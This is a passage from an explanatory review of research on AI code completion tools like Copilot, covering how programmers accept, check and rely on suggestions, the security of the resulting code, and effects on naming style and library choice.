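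Even in acceleration, when programmers already had a plan, suggestions sometimes added a decision they hadn't made. While working on the chat server, one participant saw Copilot include a useful check that two clients were distinct, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered it on the first attempt.

### Beginners who follow the suggestions

Beginners have less of a plan to compare suggestions with. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, observed 19 students in the last week of their first programming course. None had used Copilot before. Each had 30 minutes to write the part of the game Minesweeper that reads a grid and counts the mines around every empty cell.

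In one pattern, which the researchers call "shepherding", students spent most of their time trying to get Copilot to produce the code they thought they needed. Some typed out a suggestion by hand, often character for character, instead of pressing Tab (a "slow accept"). The researchers suspect that beginners are uneasy about inserting large amounts of code they didn't write. At least once, 13 of the 19 students accepted code and then immediately deleted it without changing it. Many wrote very little from scratch and mainly adapted Copilot's suggestions.

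The slow accept is the reverse of Mealey's example, because the student typed every character of code that the model wrote.

In "drifting", students moved aimlessly from one suggestion to the next, accepting, adapting and deleting code. Some adapted incorrect code and ended up further from a solution. One student accepted many suggestions, including some that could not have helped, but said near the end, "It kind of feels like it's generating what I'm thinking." A programmer who sees plausible code may feel that they had meant to write it all along, so saying "that's what I wanted" is weak evidence that they had it in mind before they saw it.

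In some cases, students clearly had not already thought of the code Copilot suggested. It stored a grid in a two-dimensional array, which the course hadn't yet covered, and several students said they had learned something new. Another said the suggested code handled a case they hadn't thought of. These benefits to learners come from the tool rather than the student's plan.

All of this happened under a time limit, within half an hour of first using Copilot, and students might drift less with practice. Programming experience probably helps too, but it doesn't always prevent drifting. One undergraduate in the study by Barke and colleagues made the least progress of anyone on their task, and admitted to having been "a little too reliant on Copilot".

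### How the time divides

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measured what programmers do during a session with Copilot. The 21 participants, recruited from a large organisation, included software engineers, researchers and graduate interns. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each worked for up to about 20 minutes on one of eight tasks, nearly always in Python, using the August 2022 version of Copilot.

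Immediately after the session, each participant watched a recording of it. The researchers had divided the recording into short segments at each moment when Copilot displayed a suggestion or the programmer accepted or rejected one. Participants labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, producing 3,137 labels in total. The method relies on memory, but programmers know better than an observer whether they were reading a suggestion or thinking about something else.

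| Activity | Average share of the session |
|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Writing new code | 14.1% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% |
| Writing a prompt for Copilot | 11.6% |
| Running, testing or debugging code | 11.3% |
| Thinking about what to write next | 10.9% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% |
| Editing code they had written themselves | 4.3% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
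| Accepting a suggestion to check it later | 1.4% |
| Writing documentation, or not thinking about the code | 0.5% |

Programmers spent 51.5% of the average session on five of these activities that exist only because of Copilot: checking suggestions, prompting, waiting, editing suggestions and postponing a check. With ordinary completion, by contrast, half of the selections that Hellendoorn and colleagues recorded took less than a second.

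The share of time spent checking suggestions may be too low, because each segment could have only one label, and a segment in which the programmer read a suggestion and then began to type was supposed to be labeled by what they typed. But there was no comparison group working without Copilot, and reading suggestions may have replaced some of the time people would otherwise have spent writing the same code or searching the web for it. The tasks were also short and set by the researchers, and half of the participants were still learning the tool. People probably spend less time repairing suggestions from today's models, so the percentages are likely out of date.

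### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Companies can't ask millions of users to label recordings, so they mostly rely on the acceptance rate. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions. Bakal and colleagues found that developers at another company accepted an average of 33% of Copilot's suggestions. JetBrains reported a similar rate, about 30%, for its cloud-based completion in 2026, even though models had improved enormously in the meantime. The rate may have stayed level because developers of these tools use better models to attempt longer and harder suggestions. The products also differ in which suggestions they filter out before display.

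Acceptance rates varied widely between people and situations. Individual participants accepted from 14% to 61% of suggestions. Participants accepted 31% of suggestions that appeared after they had been writing new code, compared with 58% of those that appeared after they had been waiting for one. A high acceptance rate may mean that people are relying on the tool to supply the code, so it isn't a sign that they already intended to write it.

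The acceptance rate also counts a suggestion as accepted even if the programmer later edits or deletes it. Participants in the study sometimes pressed Tab before they had decided whether to keep the code. Some wanted to read it in normal colours instead of grey. Others received a function one line at a time and couldn't judge any line until they had seen the rest. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before deciding, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes. This would exclude the code that the Minesweeper students accepted and immediately deleted, but it would still miss the suggestions they typed out by hand instead of pressing Tab.

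An accepted suggestion can also be wrong, and the acceptance rate still counts it as a success. One participant wanted to find the two most closely correlated features in a dataset, and wrote a comment asking for the position of the highest correlation "excluding 1". Copilot's code returned values instead of positions, so the participant rejected it. They then rewrote the comment to ask for the two most correlated features, but lost the exclusion in the rewording, and accepted a line that finds the highest number in the whole correlation table. Every feature has a correlation of 1 with itself, so unless the participant had already removed those entries, the line finds a feature paired with itself.

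### Felt and measured speed

GitHub's *Research*, which summarises a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, gives the main argument for using the acceptance rate anyway. The company surveyed more than 2,000 developers in the United States about whether Copilot made them more productive, and compared their answers with data on how they used it. The number of characters Copilot contributed and the number of suggestions people kept both correlated with felt productivity, but the acceptance rate correlated most strongly. Developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. The rate is thus a reasonable measure of whether people find the tool helpful, though an accepted suggestion that needs reworking is not quite what the programmer already had in mind.

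Programmers can misjudge whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They mainly used Cursor, which combines completion with chat and an agent, so the trial did not test tab completion alone. For the tasks without AI, METR banned completion based on language models but allowed ordinary completion, which it evidently regarded as part of normal programming.

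Newer results suggest that AI speeds programmers up. In a follow-up with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, although neither result was statistically significant. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. In a separate METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold speed-up, but METR warned that people tend to overestimate such effects. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone, not counting suggestions at the cursor, have more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, assuming that code quality has not changed.

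### When developers turn to chat

Most participants in the 2022 studies had to explore through comments and ghost text, but later programmers could ask a chat assistant instead. A study at the software company SAP compared these two ways of working with Copilot. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) presented the first results, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) added the developers' own assessments.

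The study followed 22 professional developers for four days. On the first and last days, they completed short assigned tasks in coding, debugging, documentation, testing, summarising and brainstorming. Half of them did the first day's tasks without Copilot. On the days in between, they did their normal work and kept a record of it.

During the set tasks, 14 of the 20 developers with usable recordings relied more on suggestions in the code than on chat. Those who had tried both preferred suggestions in the code for simple coding tasks and small changes. They preferred chat for debugging, for tasks other than coding, and whenever the answer depended on a larger part of the program or needed an explanation. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggested choosing one or the other before starting, based on how much context and explanation the task requires.

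Developers who used only Copilot's in-code suggestions or only its chat finished faster than those without Copilot and found the work less demanding. Those who used both in the same task had neither advantage. In-code suggestions were associated with shorter times when developers used up to 13 per task, and chat when they sent up to six prompts. The researchers think that switching between the two takes effort. But the developers chose how to use Copilot, and someone whose first approach is failing will naturally send more prompts and try the other tool. Long task times may therefore be as much a reason for switching as a result of it.

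The records of normal work suggest that using AI still takes effort, as it did in 2022. The developers used it for just over half of their development tasks, which also included testing and reviewing code. They rated those tasks as more mentally demanding than similar tasks without AI (4.7 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more productive. They may have used AI mainly for harder tasks, although most said it was most useful for monotonous ones.

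The preference for chat on open-ended problems fits the distinction between acceleration and exploration. If developers now take those problems to chat, more of what they accept with Tab should be code they already had in mind. The SAP recordings only partly support this, because the developers often used inline suggestions by trial and error, generating a lot of code and discarding much of it. A programmer who tries several suggestions to see which one works is still exploring, even if each is a single line.

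## Do programmers check suggestions before they accept them?

The second condition, effective checking, requires oversight, meaning that programmers are able to judge suggested code and actually do so, rejecting or correcting what is wrong. The power to reject a suggestion is not enough, because every AI completion tool gives it even to programmers who press Tab without reading.

Programmers turn down about two thirds of what Copilot shows them, and participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues spent over a fifth of their time checking suggestions. Neither figure shows whether they turn down the right ones. To measure oversight, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong and what the programmer did with them.

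### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested this with first-year students. They built Clover, a VS Code extension that uses Google's Gemini 3 model and works much like Copilot but suggests only one line at a time. They mixed attention checks, which are deliberately wrong suggestions, into the ordinary ones to see whether the programmer notices. A student who needs `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one. In `customer_total`, the equivalent would be `total -= order.amount`. Every name in that line exists, and at a glance it looks like the line the programmer expects.

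The students were taking the second course in an introductory sequence, taught in Java, and their instructor normally prohibited generative AI. After a warm-up, they had an hour to solve the "rainfall problem", a common exercise in research on programming education. The researchers didn't tell them about the attention checks in advance, because a warning would have changed how they read the suggestions. The analysis covers 55 students and excludes one who took exceptionally long to respond to suggestions.

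A student failed a check by accepting the wrong line with Tab or typing it in full. Students who pressed Tab but immediately edited or deleted the line passed, which is fair because some programmers accept code to read it properly. For each student, Hutchison and colleagues calculated the share of attention checks failed and the tab-acceptance rate, which is the share of all displayed suggestions the student accepted with Tab and did not immediately change.

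The two rates had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the students ranked in the same order on both and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions therefore tended to accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

None of the researchers' other measures predicted failed checks or task scores nearly as well. Dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's next action, had a correlation of −0.26 with failed checks, so students who took longer failed slightly fewer. The task score, the number of tests the finished program passed, had a correlation of −0.17 with failed checks and −0.10 with tab acceptance. With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual level, so all three could be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent about dwell time and task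 score. Its results section gives a correlation of −0.17, meaning that students who took longer did slightly worse, but its discussion section states that they did slightly better.

The score was too coarse to show small differences in how careful students were. Of the 55 students, 22 passed all 26 tests, and the average of 10.4 implies that the other 33 passed practically none. Dwell time is also hard to interpret. It averaged 12 seconds, long enough to read a single line several times, but a student may have spent those seconds rereading the assignment. A short time may mean that a student accepted a line carelessly or that an experienced student saw immediately that it was wrong.

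### Willingness to accept and ability to judge

The correlation of 0.73 does not show on its own that students who pressed Tab often had poor judgement. Anyone who accepts more suggestions of every kind will also accept more wrong ones, even if they judge code as well as anyone else. Part of the correlation also comes from overlap between the two measures. The tab-acceptance rate includes attention checks, so a student who accepts a wrong line with Tab raises both rates.

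An invented example separates the two possibilities. Programmer A accepts 60% of good suggestions and 30% of bad ones, while programmer B accepts 30% of good suggestions and 8% of bad ones. If we compare only the shares of bad suggestions they accept, B seems almost four times as careful.

Psychologists analyse decisions like these with signal detection theory. It assumes that every suggestion gives the programmer some impression of how right it looks. Good suggestions look better on average, but impressions vary, so some bad suggestions look better than some good ones. The programmer accepts anything that looks better than a personal threshold. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression of a good suggestion and that of a bad one, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread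 for both kinds, the index is:

d′ = z(share of good suggestions accepted) − z(share of bad suggestions accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. For the two programmers:

- A: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78
- B: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.08) = −0.524 − (−1.405) ≈ 0.88

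A d′ of 0 would mean that the programmer could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. If A saw one good and one bad suggestion side by side, A would pick the good one about 71% of the time, and B would do so about 73% of the time. B is slightly better at telling them apart, but the main difference is that B accepts fewer suggestions. If B accepted suggestions more readily and took 60% of the good ones, as A does, B would also take about 27% of the bad ones, nearly as many as A.

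Programmers' willingness to accept suggestions still affects the code. Suppose programmers A and B each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 200 are bad. A accepts 480 good and 60 bad ones, so 11% of what A accepts is bad. B accepts 240 good and 16 bad ones, so the bad share is 6%. Now suppose a better model makes only 20 bad suggestions in 1,000. If A accepts good and bad suggestions at the same rates as before, A accepts 588 good and 6 bad ones, and the bad share falls to 1% even though A is no better at checking.

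To calculate d′ for the students who used Clover, the researchers would have to know how often each one accepted suggestions that were definitely good. The ordinary suggestions can't stand in for these because Gemini makes mistakes of its own. Each student would also need to see a fair number of attention checks, because with just four, a student's failure rate can only be measured in steps of 25 percentage points. The study does show that some students accepted lines that were wrong for what they were doing, so pressing Tab isn't in itself evidence that anyone has checked the code.

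### What eye tracking adds

Logs record how long a suggestion was on the screen, but not whether the programmer looked at it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an eye tracker to find out how people read Copilot's code. The researchers recruited 28 people from a university and gave them three Java projects in which Copilot had already written some of the functions. These functions contained 12 bugs, including one in a zoo management program that gave a lion feathers instead of fur.

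The participants' eyes often moved back and forth between the code and the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts. The researchers think people were looking for mismatches. Comparing code with a comment is more thorough than looking for an expected loop or function name, because the comment describes what the code is supposed to do. Someone who compared the ten-line `customer_total` with its description would have a good chance of noticing that the description doesn't mention a discount.

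Half of the participants knew from the start that Copilot had written the code. They fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% in the other group, and also found the work more demanding. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 never realised that an AI had written the code. Programmers always know that ghost text comes from a model, and people evidently check code more thoroughly when they know this.

Yet even the better group didn't fix over 40% of the bugs, though their only task was to find and fix them and they had 20 minutes for each project. A programmer who presses Tab in the middle of other work has much less time and no particular reason to expect a bug. However, 12 of the participants had only just finished an introductory Java course, and some may have noticed bugs that they couldn't fix.

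In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking with real ghost text to study 21 students in a first programming course as they wrote a short C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT. The program had to work out whether a list of numbers contained more positive or more negative ones, and 20 students finished it within the 35 minutes allowed. Some students used the tools to produce code they already had in mind and could ignore wrong or unhelpful suggestions. For others, the suggestions interrupted their thinking or led them in the wrong direction. Prather and colleagues recorded new difficulties of this kind in eight students, and students with lower grades tended to have more of them.

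These students had been warned, because their instructor had used Copilot in front of the class from the first day and often discussed its mistakes. The results suggest that how well programmers check a suggestion depends partly on whether they already know what they want to write.

Programmers may also look at AI code less closely in general. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) found that people directed less visual attention to code from Copilot than to code written by a person. This could be a sign of carelessness, or Copilot's code may have been simpler and more conventional, and so quicker to read.

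### Checking by running the code

Programmers do much of their checking after the code is in the file. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable. Of these accounts, 506 were clear enough to classify, and many mentioned more than one kind of check.

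| How the researcher checked the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Examined the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Relied on expert knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
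| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

These are minimum figures, because the team counted a check only if the account mentioned it, and some people surely read the code without saying so. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents and Copilot for 12%, so most of them probably copied code from a chat window instead of pressing Tab. That should have given them more chance to read it.

Running the code is a good check when a mistake would be visible. Several respondents thought a plot needed no further checking, because they could see whether it was the one they wanted. Running the code also shows whether an error message has gone away, and in 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging it was the only check. It reveals much less when the program produces a plausible number, as `customer_total` does. One respondent therefore made two small data files for which the answer was easy to work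 out, and ran the code on those.

Programmers can also check less as the work goes on. One researcher wrote that the longer and more complicated the code became, "the less I read it". Another usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, and admitted to "frequently running untested code".

Experience made little difference to which checks people reported, or how many. But those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves to do the task, while more experienced people trusted themselves more. O'Brien and colleagues also found that respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they had used, but was higher among those who had more confidence in the tool. Someone may therefore feel sure that a suggestion is right because they trust the tool, whether or not they have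 examined the code.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

People over-rely on automated advice in many fields besides programming. Psychologists who study automation aim for calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system to the extent that it is reliable, rather than for maximum trust or general suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues summarise several experiments on what affects this calibration. People rely on an AI more when its answers are hard to check. Explanations can make them rely on it more even when it is wrong. Making people work on a problem before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but takes more effort.

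AI completion has two of the features that these experiments associate with over-reliance. Accepting ten lines takes one keystroke, while checking them takes much longer. The suggestion also often appears before the programmer has worked out their own version. Programmers who already have the line in mind are partly protected from the second problem.

Past experience with ordinary completion may add to the problem. Programmers who have used it for years have learned that whatever Tab inserts at least exists and fits the grammar. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers. Those who used an AI tool that had been tampered with to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure programs. The participants also trusted code completion tools significantly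 more than tools that generate code on request, although both can use a language model.

### The first security experiments

Security flaws are a hard test of how well programmers check suggestions, because insecure code usually works. Suppose the shop's program looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into a database command. It will find every ordinary name correctly, but an attacker can type a "name" that contains further commands, and the database will carry them out. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. Running the program with normal names will never reveal the flaw, so the programmer has to know about it and look for it.

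In 2022, two teams published experiments on whether people write less secure code with AI. Both used versions of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the original Copilot, but they reached different conclusions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of short security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three of them could use an AI assistant in a separate window and copy its answers into their code. The group with AI wrote secure solutions less often than the group without it on four of the five tasks analysed. On the database task, 36% of those with AI wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without. Participants with AI were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

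A programmer can check a suggestion carefully and still miss a security flaw, as one participant did. The task was to sign a message cryptographically, and the assistant's answer was insecure but worked, apart from a missing line that loads a library. The participant worked out what was missing from the error messages, fixed it and wrote tests to confirm that the signing worked. Once the code passed, the participant submitted it without having checked its security.

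*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that suggestions had little effect on the rate of severe security bugs. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, with 11 functions and a set of tests to run. Half of them received short grey suggestions in their editor, much like Copilot's. Among functions that compiled, these students averaged fewer severe security bugs per line than the others, and the study estimated that any increase was at most 10%.

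The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Each short task was built around a known security problem, such as encryption or database access, for which the assistant often proposed an unsafe method. Most of the flaws in the shopping list were memory errors, which are easy to make in C with or without AI. Perry and colleagues also saw mixed results on their one C task. Their participants could get a complete answer by pasting in the task description, while the students writing the shopping list got short pieces of code inside their own programs.

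The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, partly because the teams tested for different things. Perry and colleagues looked for any difference between the groups. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the AI group was more than 10% worse, so their result doesn't rule out a small harm. Perry and colleagues' evidence of harm was also weaker than it may seem. Only 14 of their participants worked without AI, and when they combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

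Sandoval and colleagues also traced the bugs to their source. Among the students with AI, 36% of bugs came from suggestions they had accepted, which made up about 34% of their code. The accepted code was thus about as buggy as the code they wrote themselves. The accepted code might have had fewer bugs if the students had been good at filtering out bad suggestions.

The researchers followed one bug that stored the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program could later read memory that had been reused. Among the students with AI, 24 had this bug in their finished programs. Together they had seen it in 230 suggestions and accepted 23% of them. This low rate is weak evidence of careful selection, because they all still submitted the bug, and some had written it themselves without accepting it from the tool. They had presumably rejected most of those suggestions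 for other reasons, or just kept typing.

### Newer experiments with professionals

Later experiments used better models and recruited working developers. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 freelance professionals for two Java tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server and obtaining a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without AI. They knew the researchers would assess the security of their code.

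On the Gmail task, 91% of the developers who used Copilot produced a working program, compared with 45% of those who didn't. But none of the programs was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to their security. For example, none of the encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, the developers said no for only three of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and eight of the 44 written without it. This difference was not significant either, so professionals may overestimate the security of their own code almost as much as that of a model's code.

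Jost and colleagues assigned 159 freelance developers to the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and asked them to build a small web application. Each program earned one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided. Working programs averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. The AI groups stored passwords insecurely less often than the group without AI (19% compared with 40%). But over 90% of programs in every group were open to forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command.

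The better password storage may have had nothing to do with checking, because a developer who accepts a good suggestion without reading it gets the same result as one who studies it first. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and some of them described testing and correcting what Gemini gave them. One less knowledgeable participant admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure. But experience helps people write their own code as well as check a model's, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects because they saw only the finished programs.

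Current models are much stronger than those in these experiments, and their suggestions probably contain fewer such flaws. They can also help check code when asked. Mousavi and colleagues reopened the Copilot chats after the experiment and asked for a review based on security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 connections that allowed outdated encryption but missed several flaws in the Gmail programs. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot during the experiment. One asked for a second look, and Copilot removed a serious flaw. The other received a list of recommendations and finished the task without acting on any.

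## Do suggestions change what programmers write?

The third condition, little influence on the code, requires that the programmer would have written much the same thing without the tool. Nobody can check this directly, because a programmer who has accepted the ten-line version of `customer_total` never wrote an unaided version and can't now write one uninfluenced by the suggestion. Researchers have to estimate what the programmer would have written from other people's code, or from code the same programmer wrote at another time.

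### Estimating code that nobody wrote

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether suggestions make names longer. Every programmer has two possible results, the average length of their names with the tool (L₁) and without it (L₀). The effect on that programmer is L₁ − L₀, but only one of the two ever happens. A randomised trial gets round this by letting chance decide who uses the tool. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so that:

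average effect ≈ average L₁ of those with the tool − average L₀ of those without it

The average effect in even a good trial can hide changes that cancel out. If suggestions lead terse programmers to write longer names and wordy programmers to write shorter ones, the average length may stay the same although everyone's code has changed. Some researchers therefore also measure how much programs differ from one another.

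A before-and-after comparison uses programmers' earlier code to estimate what they would have written without the tool, but their projects, employers and habits may also have changed. Repository counts compare code that seems to come from AI with other code in the same repositories (stored projects). They cover a lot of real work, but programmers choose when to use AI. If they use it mainly for routine code, AI code will look simple whatever effect the tool has on what they write.

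*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) compares automatic checks of the code immediately before and after each AI-written commit, or saved set of changes, in over 6,000 GitHub repositories. This shows which problems each commit introduced, but not whether the programmer would have introduced the same ones by hand.

Recent repositories also mix code from different kinds of AI tools. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. Researchers can't isolate the effect of tab completion by counting the AI code in such projects.

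### Two years of editor logs

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed JetBrains logs from 800 people who used the company's editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used the JetBrains AI assistant, which offers completion and chat, every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The logs contain almost 152 million events, and the team chose one type of event to represent each of five aspects of the developers' work. They also surveyed 62 professional developers who had used AI tools.

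| Aspect and what the logs counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, others | Survey answers about the effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity: characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82.3% more productive |
| Code quality: debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | 48.4% better code, 9.7% worse |
| Editing: deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% edited more, 6.5% less |
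| Reuse: pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% used more outside code, 19.4% less |
| Context switching: returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% switched more, 21% less |

Each trend is the monthly change in the count, so an increase of 587 characters per month adds up to about 13,500 more characters in the last month than in the first. Typing grew about eight times as fast among AI users as among the others, and deletions grew about 13 times as fast. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that people with AI produce more code but also discard more.

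Most survey respondents felt more productive, but half saw no change in how often they edited their code, even though the logs showed one. The respondents came from a research panel and the logs from anonymous devices, so no one's answers can be matched to their own behaviour. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to rely on programmers' impressions that a tool has changed their work very little.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from how the team selected them. The AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, while the others only had to be active at the beginning and end of the two years. Choosing people who were reliably active towards the end can produce a rising trend by itself. The AI users were also more active in general, and some of the "non-users" may have used Copilot or ChatGPT. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore treat the differences as associations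 and don't claim that AI caused them.

None of the five counts measures the code itself. A developer could type and delete far more than before and still write the same program, so the logs are evidence of a change in how people work, but they don't show whether the third condition is met.

### The structure of AI code in real projects

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments in which programmers said that an AI tool had generated code. They identified the function or file each comment described, then looked in the same project for code of similar size, in the same language, written before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other units and for 7,471 whole files.

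The team compared the two kinds of code on 77 measures, including the number of branches, the depth of nesting and the links between classes. Many differences were statistically significant, as even trivial ones tend to be in such a large sample, but nearly all were small. The team expressed the size of each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In C++, for example, human-written classes built on slightly more layers of other classes (d = 0.22). If the number of layers followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen human-written class would have more layers than an AI-written one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

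The files differed more in style. AI-written files had a higher proportion of comments and less duplicated code, with 14% of lines repeated elsewhere compared with 28% in human-written files. Nearly all of this gap came from copying between files. Programmers often copy an existing file and adapt it, while a model can write the new file from scratch. But duplicate detectors look for repeated text, so they may miss repeated calculations that are worded differently, such as when a model writes a new function `order_sum` in a project where `customer_total` already does the same thing.

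*Agentic Much?* found that coding agents made larger contributions than people, but in the study by Mao and colleagues, commits with AI code touched fewer files and lines than human commits. By 30 and 90 days, that AI code had also needed more follow-up changes, mostly in a minority of cases.

Given these results, AI is unlikely to have a dramatic effect on the structure of code, at least when programmers have edited the code and labelled it as AI-written. The results can't show whether AI makes functions longer, because the team matched each AI-written function with human code of similar length. Programs can also differ in important ways even when their average measurements are similar. The discount in `customer_total` changes what the shop's best customers pay, but it adds only one branch, so it hardly affects any measure of complexity.

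### Longer and more uniform names

Names have changed more visibly. For *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,074 repositories that accompany scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case (lowercase words joined by underscores, as in `customer_total`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Names also became longer. Language models tend to produce both snake_case and longer names. However, some of these trends began before language models were widely used, and the team found no clear trend in the code's complexity.

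*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) extended the question to six languages. Among repositories created in September 2025, those whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool had longer names in every language. Python function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the other repositories, and Rust names averaged 16.5, compared with 12.7. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that the names developers finished with ordinary completion were less than one character longer than average. These differences do not prove that the tools lengthened the names, and a commit message that mentions Claude may refer to a feature of the program rather than to help with writing it.

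Projects that mentioned AI made more use of the style that already prevailed for function names in their language, so the styles did not merge into one. They used more snake_case in Python and Rust and more camelCase, as in `customerTotal`, in Java and Go.

Tamura and Tsugawa also measured the diversity of naming styles. They described each repository's style with 27 numbers, such as the average length of function names, and calculated the average distance between all pairs of repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The other languages also became more uniform towards the end of the period, but they followed different paths, which makes it harder to establish a single cause. In five of the six languages, people who had worked together, directly or through shared colleagues, still had more similar styles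 than strangers did.

### The same words or the same ideas?

Programs can use the same names and phrases but solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) measured similarity in wording and in approach separately, using contest entries on Kaggle, a data science competition site. One measure compared short sequences of words in the entries. Another used a model trained to represent what code is meant to do and how it does it. Over time, entries to the same contest became more alike in their text, but Burtch found no evidence that their approaches were converging.

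*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reached a different conclusion for small algorithmic problems. Participants' solutions were more often correct when they used a language model, but also much more alike, even when the researchers compared only correct solutions. The researchers found no such effect on system design tasks, such as planning a calendar application. The type of task may explain the disagreement with Burtch, since a short algorithmic problem often has a standard solution that a model readily supplies, while a contest rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed.

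Programs written with AI can be similar for reasons other than the AI's influence. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), over 80% of students reused AI code with little or no change, and their programs were very similar. But the assignment supplied a skeleton and detailed requirements, so the students might well have written similar programs without AI.

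### Popular libraries and languages

Choosing a library matters more than choosing a name, because the rest of the program comes to depend on it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that did not say which library to use. Python has thousands of widely downloaded libraries, but each model used only 32 to 39. NumPy, a library for numerical work, was the most used and appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which could have encouraged this, although other wordings gave similar results.

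The models also strongly preferred Python. When the researchers asked for initial code for projects that need high speed, such as a trading platform, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs. These models are old, and current ones may choose better. The preference also matters little for completion, because the programmer has already chosen a language by the time ghost text appears. A suggestion can still influence the choice of library by calling one that the programmer had not considered.

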